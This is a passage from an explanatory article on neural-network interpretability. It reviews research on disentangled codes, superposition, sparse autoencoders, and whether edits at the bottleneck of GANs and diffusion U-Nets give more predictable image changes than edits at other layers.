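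The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that the right method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested how well existing methods did this by comparing six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with a different penalty. They trained each variant with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same architecture and a code of ten values. The datasets included the true factors, so the researchers could score each model's code with six measures of disentanglement.

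On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed.

That would matter less if people could identify the lucky runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested signals such as the reconstruction error and the size of the penalty, but none consistently went with high scores. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength that had scored best elsewhere. With the same dataset and measure but a new seed, this choice matched or beat a random model 80.7% of the time. The figure was 59.3% with a new dataset, and 54.9% with both a new dataset and a new measure, little better than chance.

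They also found no reliable sign that a disentangled code let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They acknowledge that this result is weaker because the models they tested were not reliably disentangled. The datasets were also fairly toy-like, and none of the six measures involves a person trying to read a code. Still, a designer who has no labels and wants a readable code would have to train many models without knowing which one to keep.

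### What fixes the axes

Later work proves that a network can recover the true factors if it has some extra information. When the data mix the factors linearly, knowing that the factors are independent is enough, provided that no more than one of them is Gaussian. For example, if a and b are uniform, then u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because v must be zero when u is as large as it can be. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to find the original axes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is no longer enough once the mixing can be nonlinear, for much the same reason as in the percentile example.

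Labels can make it possible to recover the underlying factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each example comes with an observed label, such as a time or a category, and that the factors are independent once the label is known. The label must also change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. If the label affects both the mean and the variance of each of n Gaussian factors, 2n + 1 suitably different label values are enough.

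The two-halves images show why this works. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of a and b. Suppose both variances are 1 by day, and at night the variance of a rises to 4 while that of b stays at 1. The covariance of u and v is then 0 by day and 1.5 at night. If the network must find coordinates that are independent both by day and at night, it can no longer choose u and v. People have to group the images, but they don't have to specify what a and b are.

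Video can supply similar information. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, assume that most factors barely change from one frame to the next, while a few change a lot. If only *a* rises by 1, the code (*a*, *b*) changes by (1, 0) and the rotated code by (0.71, 0.71). The squared changes add up to 1 for both codes, so a penalty on squares is the same for each. The absolute changes add up to 1 for the first code and 1.41 for the rotated one, so a penalty on absolute values is lower for the first code.

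A third route is to use examples in which someone has forced a factor to a fixed value. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that, under assumptions about the decoder, such examples can reveal the factors, though not their order or scale.

These theorems assume that the model has the right form, that training finds the best solution and that data is unlimited. They also assume that the factors satisfy certain conditions, which nobody can fully check without knowing the factors. But they do show that the meaning has to come from something other than the narrowness of the code.

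If an unknown R has scrambled the code, a person can also try to unscramble it after training. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) left the original network unchanged and trained a second, invertible network to translate its code into blocks of values, one block per concept. They defined each concept with pairs of images that share it, such as two animals of the same species. An extra block holds the information not covered by these concepts, and the translation loses no information because it is invertible.

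An autoencoder for colored digits had a code of 64 values. Esser and colleagues estimated that the digit needed 12 and the color 19, leaving 33 for the extra block. In a classifier trained to recognize digits regardless of color, the digit needed 22 and the color 11. Even after translation, each readable unit was a group of at least 11 values.

### More features than dimensions

All of this assumes that the code has enough dimensions for some R to give each factor its own coordinate. Such an R may not exist, because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a narrow layer should be easy to read.

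Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter code h and expands it again:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a list of constants learned in training. Each column of W is the direction in the code that stands for one feature. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature.

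With five features and a two-value code, the result depends on how often the features are present. If they are nearly always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three, much as PCA would. If they are rare, it keeps all five. When Elhage and colleagues made the features equally important and each present 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon.

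To see how two numbers can hold five features, give each direction length 1. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, multiplying by Wᵀ gives

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

Setting each constant to −0.31 cancels the small positive errors, and ReLU removes the negative ones. The result, (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), correctly shows only feature 1, but too weakly. Making the directions slightly longer offsets this.

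If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, their directions largely cancel and the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0). The network misses both features and produces feature 2, which is absent. But when each feature is present 5% of the time, exactly one is present in about 20% of inputs and two or more in only about 2%, so these occasional mistakes add less error than ignoring three features would. Without the ReLU, interference would add too much error, so a linear network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

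The result is hard to interpret for a person who looks only at the code. If the first axis lies along the direction of feature 1, a reading of 0.31 on that axis could mean that feature 1 is weakly present, or that feature 2 or feature 5 is fully present. Rotating the axes only changes which features get mixed up, because there are five features and only two axes. Narrowing the layer further makes the problem worse if the network still has to represent the same features.

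When two features always occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores (a + b)/√2 and discards the difference. The network behaves more like PCA as features become more common or more correlated, and more like the pentagon as they become rarer. Several outside researchers reproduced the basic results, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings carry over to real networks. They suspect that superposition is one reason disentanglement is hard, since work on disentanglement usually looks for a few important factors, such as an object's orientation, while a real network may depend on many rare features that matter only in total. They also suggest, without having tested it, that the penalty in a variational autoencoder could encourage superposition, because a sum of many rare features looks more Gaussian than any one of them.

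The nonlinearity in the narrow layer makes some difference. Ting's galaxy network sets negative code values to zero, which rules out most rotations and so distinguishes the individual coordinates from other directions. In the toy networks, when the same step was added to the middle layer, many of its units each represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, though, more units responded to several unrelated features.

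### Wider codes with fewer active values

If overlapping directions are the problem, one remedy is to give the features more room. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h of a layer in a trained network and encodes them as a longer list f, in which most values are zero:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training lowers ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣᵢfᵢ. The second term penalizes total activity, with strength λ. The columns of W_d usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing ĥ by scaling f down and W_d up.

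For the pentagon, a sparse autoencoder with five units could give each feature its own unit. If a code points along direction 1, the decoder can reconstruct it from unit 1 with a value of 1, or from units 2 and 5 with values of 1.62 each. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is λ in the first case and 3.24λ in the second. The correct description, with one active unit, therefore has the lower penalty.

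Elhage and colleagues discussed this approach in 2022 and mentioned early success by Sharkey and colleagues on toy models. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, expanded a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into 4,096 features. Many of the features were much easier for people to describe than the neurons. The alternative is to train a network without superposition from the start. In the toy models, penalizing the middle layer's activity prevents superposition, but the network then makes larger errors because it has to drop features.

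Limiting the number of dimensions is thus a different constraint from limiting how many are active at once, and the second helps a reader more. Limiting dimensions leaves the axes free to rotate and may push features into superposition, while limiting activity breaks the rotational symmetry and encourages rare features to separate. A person reading a dense code of 32 values has to consider all 32 for every input. With 4,096 features of which 20 are active, the person looks at only 20, though somebody first has to work out what each of the 4,096 represents.

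Sparsity suits some data better than others. A galaxy always has a size, a tilt and a brightness, so a code that is mostly zeros is an unnatural way to record them. It would probably need separate units for different ranges of tilt. For a few properties that are always present, a short code with some extra information to fix its axes seems better. A wide, sparse code fits text better, because each passage contains only a few of the many possible topics and names.

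### Trouble with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders also lack the completeness that makes a true bottleneck attractive, because they are usually attached to a network that keeps using the original h. The difference between h and ĥ still affects the output, but a person who reads f will miss it. Some of that difference comes from the sparsity penalty, which makes the values too small. If the correct value of a unit is 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Newer designs reduce this error by limiting the number of active units directly.

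The features can also be misleading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found units that appeared to detect words beginning with a certain letter but did not activate for some of those words. A more specific unit, such as one for the word "short", activated instead. This happens because the penalty is lower for one active unit than for two. A label that fits every case a person has looked at may therefore fail on others, so the code does not meet the test for readability, which is whether people can predict when a value will occur.

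Sparsity doesn't fully solve the problem of identification either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 units on the same layer of a language model, changing only the random seed. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. Each run could still give a useful description, but their disagreement makes it hard to claim that either has found the units the network really uses.

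In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. Text has structure of its own, and some of it survives passing through a random network. A feature that people can describe may therefore reflect the text and little of what the network has learned.

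Practical results have also been mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that used sparse features with ones trained directly on the activations. They found no consistent advantage for the sparse features, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse features did, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. When people already knew the concept and had labeled examples, fitting a direction to the original activations worked at least as well as searching through thousands of learned features. Detecting known concepts is not the best test, however, of a method meant to reveal unexpected ones.

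## Are edits at the bottleneck more predictable than edits elsewhere?

People can sometimes control a network's output by editing a code whose individual values they cannot interpret, because a useful edit may change many values together. In image generators, which provide most of the evidence, edits to the bottleneck have usually had more predictable effects than edits to the noise that a diffusion model starts from or predicts. There is much less evidence that bottleneck edits are more predictable than equally well-chosen edits to other internal layers, and several methods make predictable edits in those layers too.

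### Directions in a GAN's code

StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, first converts its random code z into a second code w, usually of 512 values, and feeds w to every layer of the generator. Adding a vector to w edits the image. To find good vectors, researchers used to need labeled images or a trained classifier for each attribute. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis instead. They drew many random codes, computed w for each and found the principal directions of w. If these are the columns of V, the edit is

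w′ = w + Vx

Each entry of x works as a slider. The method needs no labels, but a person still has to move each slider and name it.

Across the models tested, only about the first 20 directions changed the viewpoint or layout, and the first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance. In a model of cats, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomizing the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. Randomizing only the first eight had the opposite effect. When the test used eight random directions instead, randomizing them changed almost nothing, and fixing them preserved almost nothing. So even in a compact code that determines the image, most directions have no distinct meaning.

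The edits also changed fewer unrelated features when they reached only part of the generator. In a model of faces, the second principal direction turned the head and changed the apparent gender. When Härkönen and colleagues fed the altered w to the first three layers only, the head turned with much less change in gender and identity. Another direction changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, and restricting it to later layers left mostly the lighting change. This complicates the case for editing at the point that controls everything, because the edits were more predictable when the change entered only some layers. Some features remained linked. Making a car sportier also changed the background to an open road, and the slider for wrinkles had no significant effect on children.

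Härkönen and colleagues compared layers as sources of edit directions. For StyleGAN, principal directions computed from w worked better than ones computed from later features and then translated back into w. For BigGAN, another GAN, the first linear layer gave more useful directions than later layers. In both cases they applied the edits to the code, so these results don't show how well editing a later layer directly would have worked.

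### The middle of a diffusion model

A GAN runs its generator once per image, but a diffusion model runs its network at every denoising step, so it has a separate set of internal codes for each step (*Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, 2024). *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) proposed using the deepest layer of the U-Net at every step and named it h-space. In a typical model of faces, the image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values and the deepest layer has 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768.

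Their method depends on how a diffusion model computes one image from the last. In the deterministic version of the process, the U-Net receives the noisy image xₜ and predicts the noise ε in it. The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the clean image remains at step t. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

P = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε) / √αₜ

The next image, which is slightly less noisy, combines this estimate with some of the predicted noise:

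xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ P + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) ε

Suppose αₜ = 0.500 and αₜ₋₁ = 0.501. Adding 1 to one value of ε lowers the first term by 0.7078 and raises the second by 0.7064, so the next image changes by only 0.0014. Kwon and colleagues prove that the two changes nearly cancel whenever the steps are small. They fix this with an asymmetric update that uses the edited prediction in P but keeps the original prediction in the second term. The same change to ε then changes the next image by 0.7078, about 500 times as much.

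The cancellation is less of an obstacle than it seems. The U-Net's prediction is also multiplied by 0.0014 when it enters the next image, yet over a thousand steps it produces a whole picture. An edit's small changes can add up too if they keep pointing the same way. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) edited the bottleneck with the ordinary update and found that the asymmetric update strengthens edits but isn't necessary. The asymmetric update also takes more compute, because the U-Net has to run twice at each step.

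An edit adds an offset Δh to the bottleneck values. To find an offset for smiling, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into comparable vectors. Training rewards an offset for moving the image's vector in the direction that leads from "face" to "smiling face", and penalizes changes to the estimated clean image. In most of their experiments, a small extra network computed the offset from the current bottleneck values, and took about 20 minutes to train on three graphics processors. Kwon and colleagues applied the smile only during roughly the first half of the steps, when the model determines the broad content of the picture.

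They claim four properties for these edits:

- Homogeneity: the same offset has the same effect on different images. An offset optimized on one face made other faces smile, and the average of 20 offsets worked almost as well as one computed for each face.
- Linearity: a larger offset makes a larger change, and the offsets for two attributes can be added to get both. Reversing the smile offset also reversed the effect, although nobody had trained it to do so.
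- Robustness: random changes leave the picture realistic. A random vector as long as the smile offset altered the face slightly, and one three times as long gave more varied but still realistic faces.
- Consistency across timesteps: the offsets at different steps are similar enough that their average can replace them all.

The last property has limits, since the offsets moved further from their average as the process went on, and a fixed offset was less reliable for changes far outside the training photographs, such as turning a face into a Pixar character. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) gives some independent support for consistency. In its latent diffusion model, the bottleneck values for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. That paper's method uses the layer to guide style, whereas Kwon and colleagues found that their edits to it seldom changed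 an image's overall style. How easy an attribute is to steer therefore depends on the editing method as well as the layer.

### Compared with editing the noise

Kwon and colleagues mainly compared edits at the bottleneck with edits to the predicted noise, ε. They optimized a smile offset for ε with the same loss and the same asymmetric update. The offset changed the original face only slightly and distorted other faces, and they state that the example they printed was the best they could find. A random vector of the same length also severely distorted the image.

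The predicted noise is a weak baseline, however, because it is the U-Net's output. Adding a fixed offset to it amounts to subtracting a fixed pattern of pixels from the estimated clean image. A pattern that lifts the corners of one person's mouth may fall on the chin of someone in a different pose. An offset in the bottleneck passes through the decoder, which can adapt the change to each face.

The comparison between layers also relies mostly on pictures. The percentages that Kwon and colleagues report come from comparing their method with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. Eighty people chose between the two methods' results on 40 sets of images. When judging how natural the change looked, they preferred the bottleneck edit in 88% of choices for smiling and sad faces, 60% for faces turned into Pixar characters or Neanderthals, and 72% for churches. These are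 good results for a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, but they don't show whether editing another layer would have worked as well.

The starting noise is another candidate, and here Haas and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They collected generated images with and without a smile, and took the difference between the average codes of the two groups:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ⁺ − qᵢ⁻)

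Here q can stand for either the bottleneck values or the starting noise, so the same formula gives a direction in each. The bottleneck direction stabilized after a few labeled examples, while the starting noise needed more than 200 to produce a comparable smile. Needing fewer examples helps anyone who has to collect them, but Haas and colleagues show this difference with pictures of only one attribute.

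Schaerf also found the starting noise hard to control. Small changes to the noise give similar images up to a point, then the image abruptly changes completely. But this depends on the direction of the change and the kind of noise. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edited images by moving the noisy image itself at particular steps, in directions they chose by measuring how changes to that image affect the U-Net's internal features. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2024) instead extracts a different set of noise maps from an image, which simple operations can alter to shift the picture or change its colors. A person can therefore make predictable edits in the noise, but must choose the directions or noise maps more carefully.

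### One search at every layer

A more demanding test compares the bottleneck with other layers in the same U-Net. In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues trained their small editing network on each of the other layers, tuning the training settings each time. Editing the first six layers hardly changed the image visibly. Editing the layers just before and after the bottleneck produced the desired change, but good settings were hard to find. Editing later decoder layers caused severe artifacts.

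This is the best direct evidence that the bottleneck is a good place to edit. Edits to the early layers did almost nothing and edits to the neighboring layers worked, so "erratic" is the wrong word for much of the rest of the network. The bottleneck's advantage over the neighboring layers was that its training settings were easier to find.

The test probably favored the bottleneck because the editing network, apart from a normalization step, processes each grid position separately. The bottleneck has 64 positions, each of which can represent a large area of the face. A layer near the output has tens of thousands, and a smile requires coordinated changes across many of them, which this editor is badly suited to make. An editor that uses attention or convolutions over a wider area might do better there. Kwon and colleagues say they did not explore this network's design much. They also show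 the layer comparison on training images, without scores, so the comparison doesn't show how large the difference would be on new faces.

### Directions that someone has to find

Random directions can test whether the bottleneck is easy to steer in general or only along selected directions. Haas and colleagues generated many faces with a diffusion model and computed the principal directions of the bottleneck values at each step. Several of these directions changed recognizable features, including pose, age, gender and smile. They then tried random directions of the same length. These edits made only minor changes at small scales and rapidly degraded the image at larger ones.

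The second result seems to conflict with that of Kwon and colleagues, who tripled a random change and still got realistic faces. The two teams used different models, updates and scales, so the results can both be true. Together they suggest that the bottleneck tolerates random changes up to a limit, which neither team determined precisely.

The difference between principal and random directions also doesn't show that the bottleneck is special. Suppose that, in a layer of 32,768 values, moving along 100 perpendicular directions changes the picture a lot and moving along the others barely changes it. A random vector of length 1 typically has a length of only √(100/32,768), about 0.055, within those 100 directions, so most of it has little effect. Making the vector long enough to change the picture also moves the layer far along the other directions, to values unlike any the decoder was trained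 on. A wide decoder layer would probably behave much the same way. The experiment does show that principal component analysis found directions that random search would miss.

Principal directions mostly changed the whole face, so Haas and colleagues looked for local edits with a different method. They calculated which small changes to the bottleneck would most alter the U-Net's prediction for a single image, either as a whole or in a chosen region such as the eyes. This gave directions that opened and closed the mouth or eyes or raised the eyebrows. Directions found on one face had similar effects on others.

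Directions with a clear name could still change several attributes at once. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to select examples of five attributes, found a direction for each, and edited 100 random images in each of ten repetitions. They used CLIP to measure how much each edit changed all five attributes. The table gives the average change in the intended attribute's score and the largest change in any other attribute's score. The last two columns give the results after they removed each direction's overlap with the other directions.

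| Edit | Intended change | Largest other change | Intended, overlap removed | Largest other, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

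Before the correction, three of the five edits changed some other score more than the intended one. The direction for glasses changed the age score by about twice as much as the glasses score. To correct it for age alone, one computes

v′ = v − (v · a / ‖a‖²) a

where v is the direction for glasses and a is the direction for age. With all the overlaps removed, each edit had its largest effect on the right attribute, although putting glasses on a face still raised the score for a hat almost as much.

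The original mixtures may not come from the bottleneck. If glasses are more common on older people in the training images, the average difference between faces with and without glasses will include a difference in age. CLIP may have learned similar associations, so part of the measured change could be a scoring error. But a user who moves a glasses slider will get the side effects whatever their cause, so several of the uncorrected directions fail the test of steerability.

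The type of image matters too. Face photographs in this kind of dataset are aligned, so the same grid position usually covers the same part of the face. Haas and colleagues found that principal directions were less interpretable in models of churches and bedrooms. Kwon and colleagues used CLIP to train edits that worked on churches, so useful directions existed there, but finding them required a description of the desired change.

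### What swapping layers reveals

Swapping the entire bottleneck between two images requires no search for directions. Haas and colleagues did this with two generated faces, exchanging the bottleneck values at every step while keeping each image's starting noise and all later random noise fixed. High-level features such as gender moved with the bottleneck values, but the backgrounds did not. The bottleneck is therefore not a complete code for the image, because information about the background reaches the output by another route. *Training Free Content Injection Using H Space in Diffusion Models* (2024) presents an editing method that inserts one image's content into another through this layer. It criticizes an earlier method for ignoring how the inserted features and the skip connections depend on each other.

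Schaerf and her colleagues ran a broader version of the experiment. They generated two images in parallel and, at every step, copied one layer's values from the second image into the first. They repeated this for each layer in turn. In every model they found one or more layers that mainly set the picture's structure, others that set its content, and others that set its colors and surface details.

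These layers were in different places in different models. In Stable Diffusion XL, the most important layers were the bottleneck and the early decoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 they were late in the encoder, and in Kandinsky they were all in the decoder. Most models had the content layers before the surface layers, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 had them after. An engineer who learned to edit the bottleneck in XL could therefore look in the wrong place in Kandinsky.

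The full study, *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025), turns the result into an editing method that uses two of Stable Diffusion's skip connections, which bypass the bottleneck. The edit is fairly orderly: it gradually changes a painted bird into a sparrow, an eagle or another species while keeping the overall scene.

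Other work on U-Nets also finds specialized layers outside the bottleneck. *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the early and middle blocks of the decoder hold coarse layout while later blocks hold local texture. *Conditional Balance* (2025) measures how sensitive each layer is to style and to structure, then sends each kind of instruction only to the layers that respond to it, which reduced artifacts when the instructions were complex. If each layer handles a different aspect of the image, the most predictable place to edit depends on what someone wants to change.

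A swap replaces all of a layer's values with those the network computed for another image, so it shows where information is. But it doesn't show whether adding a small vector there would have the same effect on every image, which a slider requires.

### Models with no narrow middle

Many recent image generators have replaced the U-Net with a transformer, which cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and passes the vectors through a long stack of blocks. The blocks all have the same width, so there is no bottleneck to edit. Schaerf writes that the same division of labor appears in two such models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, but she spends only one sentence on this and shows no results for either model.

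*SplitFlux* (2025) identifies different blocks of Flux as important for content and for style, and uses this to separate the two in a single image and place the content in new settings. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) copied attention activations from one generation to another and traced the lettering inside images to less than 1% of the models' parameters, all in attention layers. So a model can have a small, specific target for editing without having a narrow layer.

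Methods don't always carry over from one design to the other. *MotifFlow* (2026) tests a method for transferring style between pictures in both U-Nets and Flux. In U-Nets, making the attention more selective strengthened the style. In Flux, it mostly increased color contrast and sometimes added a grid pattern, with no comparable gain in brushwork. The paper attributes part of the difference to the U-Net's convolutions, which blend neighboring features together. The U-Net was easier to control here, but for a reason that has little to do with the width of its middle layer.

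These studies of transformers deal with moving content, style or lettering. They do not show whether a single direction in some block would make any face smile as reliably as the offsets in h-space do.

### How fair were the comparisons?

Edits at the bottleneck can be predictable, but so can edits elsewhere. On faces, a person who has found a good direction in the bottleneck can usually apply it to other images, strengthen it and combine it with others. People can also make predictable edits through selected layers of a GAN, well-chosen changes to the noisy image, and skip connections. Careless edits to the bottleneck can still ruin a picture.

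Researchers have rarely searched for edit directions as thoroughly in other layers as in the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues compared principal directions with random ones in the same layer, so their comparison doesn't show what principal directions in a decoder layer would do. The same method wouldn't help with the starting noise, because the noise has equal variance in every direction. The layer-by-layer test by Kwon and colleagues comes closest to an equal search, but its editing method suited the smallest grids.

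The lengths of edits are hard to compare across layers. Haas and colleagues matched them within one layer, where this makes sense. Kwon and colleagues gave the random change in each space the same length as the smile offset found there, but the smile offset for the predicted noise barely worked on the face it came from, so its length is a poor basis for comparison. Using the same length everywhere would be no better, because values can vary more in one layer than in another. A vector of length 10 spread evenly over 32,768 values changes each one by about 0.055, which is about 1% of the typical variation if the values vary by 5, but 11% if they vary by 0.5.

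Selection also affects which edits readers see. Härkönen and colleagues found their edits by hand with an interactive tool, and Haas and colleagues illustrate a selection of their principal directions. That is reasonable when introducing a technique, but users can't learn from these examples how many of the first hundred directions are useful, or how often a good direction fails on a new image. In the comparison with predicted noise, selection favored predicted noise, because its best example was shown.

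### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use one model, one set of images and one list of attributes, and change only where the edit is made. It should compare edits at the bottleneck, its immediate neighbors, the skip connections, several decoder layers and the noisy image. Each location should get the same number of labeled examples and the same amount of computation, with an editor suited to its grid. The steps at which the edit applies should also be tuned for each location. *Scheduled Style Injection* found that varying the strength of an edit across 50 steps brought a larger gain than varying it across six decoder layers, so a poor choice of steps could easily hide the effect of the layer.

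The researchers should then match the edits by the size of their effect. For example, they could strengthen each smile edit until it raises a separate classifier's average smile score by 0.5, then compare what else changed, such as the person's identity, apparent age, background and image quality. The classifier should not be used to find the directions, and the test images should be new and picked at random. The comparison should include every result, even for attributes where the search found nothing.

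The 80 people in the user study judged pictures after the edit, so their answers show which results they preferred, not whether they could have predicted them. To test prediction, researchers could show people what a slider does to five faces, then give them a sixth face and four possible results, only one of which the slider produced. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If people did much better with sliders from the bottleneck than with sliders of equal strength from other layers, it would be fair to call the bottleneck sliders "intuitive".

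Even if edits at the bottleneck proved more predictable, that would not show that narrowness is the reason, because the bottleneck of a U-Net is also its deepest layer and the one furthest from the skip connections. Separating the effects of these properties would require comparing several networks with the same training data and depth but middle layers of different widths. If narrowness matters, edits should become easier to predict as the middle layer gets narrower.

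## Why would a narrow layer respond predictably to edits?

The usual argument is geometric. A network learns to handle the activations that occur in training, but an edit can push a layer to values unlike any of them. A wide layer has far more room for such values than a narrow one. This argument works well for random edits, but less well for edits along carefully chosen directions. It also explains why an edited output stays realistic better than why it changes in the intended way.

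### Directions the later layers have never met

Suppose a layer has 4,096 values, but its activations vary along only 32 perpendicular directions. On average, a random edit spreads its squared length evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, so the share that falls within the familiar 32 is

32 / 4,096 = 0.0078

or under 1%. An edit of length 1 typically moves the activations by about √0.0078 = 0.088 in familiar directions and by 0.996 in unfamiliar ones. To move by 1 in the familiar directions, it would need a length of about 11.3. In a layer of 32 values whose activations use all 32 dimensions, every edit lies entirely within familiar directions.

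The effect of the unfamiliar part depends on how training changed the weights that receive it. Let the next layer multiply the activations h by a matrix W. For each training example, gradient descent changes W by −ηδhᵀ, where η is the step size and δ is the error signal. This changes the next layer's response to an edit v by −ηδ(h·v), which is zero if v is perpendicular to h. If v is perpendicular to every activation in training, Wv keeps the value set by the random starting weights. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the weights that training never changes a "frozen subspace". If the next layer also has 4,096 units and each starting weight has a variance of 1/4,096, a common choice, an edit of length 1 produces a random signal of length about 1. The useful part starts at 0.088, so training would have to amplify the familiar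 directions about elevenfold for it to match the noise.

A penalty on squared weights shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. No training error pushes the frozen weights back, so Wv fades toward zero. *Minnorm training* (2018) presents an algorithm that removes such weights in deep linear networks, after which the test error no longer depends on their starting size. Random edits to a network trained this way would have weak effects rather than destructive ones. Real networks are more complicated, because the familiar directions shift during training and because many networks rescale a layer's values to a standard length, so a large useless component shrinks the useful ones.

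But people who edit networks rarely pick directions at random. The difference between two average activations always lies within the familiar directions, as do the leading principal directions. In the example, someone could use principal component analysis to find the 32 directions and edit only along those, which would make the wide layer behave like a narrow one. A narrow layer would then remove the need to search for those directions, but it wouldn't make the edits any better.

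### The right output by the wrong route

An edit can produce values that the later layers have never received, even if it moves activations only along directions they already use. For example, activations that form a circle use both dimensions of a plane, but none of them lie at the circle's center. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a language model's activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that performance falls as an edit pushes them away from it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that adding a vector to a language model's activations almost surely produces values that no prompt would produce. A random edit to a narrow layer would do the same, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and their activations are therefore isolated points. How the later layers respond to points near those activations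 matters more for predicting the effect of an edit.

An edit to a wide layer can work well if it ends in the right region. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) averages one layer's activations over Wikipedia texts in each of several languages and subtracts one average from another to get a direction. Adding the English-to-Chinese direction while the model processes English text often makes it predict a Chinese character next. Each language's activations sit in their own "basin", a region where nearby points spread apart relatively little. The paper's method adjusts the strength of each edit so that it lands inside a basin.

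An edit can also produce the expected output by a route that the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a route a hidden pathway: a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt in pretrained language models, then used a standard method that trains an edit to produce a chosen answer. On a task about gender, one kind of planted pathway dominated 81 to 100% of the successful edits. This shows that optimizing an edit can produce one that relies on a hidden pathway, but because Liu planted the pathways, the experiment doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary networks. A fully used narrow layer has no unused directions in which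 a hidden pathway could start, though it may still have unused combinations of values.

### Filling the code space

In Ting's galaxy network, many of the codes that a person could set by hand may never have reached the decoder during training. A variational autoencoder reduces this problem by pulling its codes toward a standard Gaussian, called the prior. This gives each coordinate a scale, which a layer with an uncontrolled spread lacks. Raising a coordinate from 0 to 1 keeps it well within the usual range, while about 5% of values lie beyond 2 in either direction and a value of 10 essentially never occurs.

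The noise in the code also helps. If it has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 32 coordinates, every code reaches the decoder with a random edit of length about 0.1 × √32 = 0.57. The decoder is trained to produce the right image anyway, so it learns to tolerate small edits. Larger edits can still land in gaps, because the penalty pulls the codes toward the prior but doesn't make them fill it. A GAN avoids such gaps in its random code z by drawing z from the prior throughout training. StyleGAN's second code, w, has no such guarantee and may barely use many of its dimensions, which would explain why moving w in random directions had almost no effect.

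A well-filled code space makes it likely that editing a coordinate will produce a plausible image, but it doesn't give the coordinate a meaning. A person still has to move the slider to see which image results.

### Few positions, many channels

The geometric argument is much weaker for the middle of a U-Net. The grid there has few positions, but each position has many channels, so an edit can still move the activations in many directions the network didn't encounter in training. There is also no prior to keep the values close to a known distribution.

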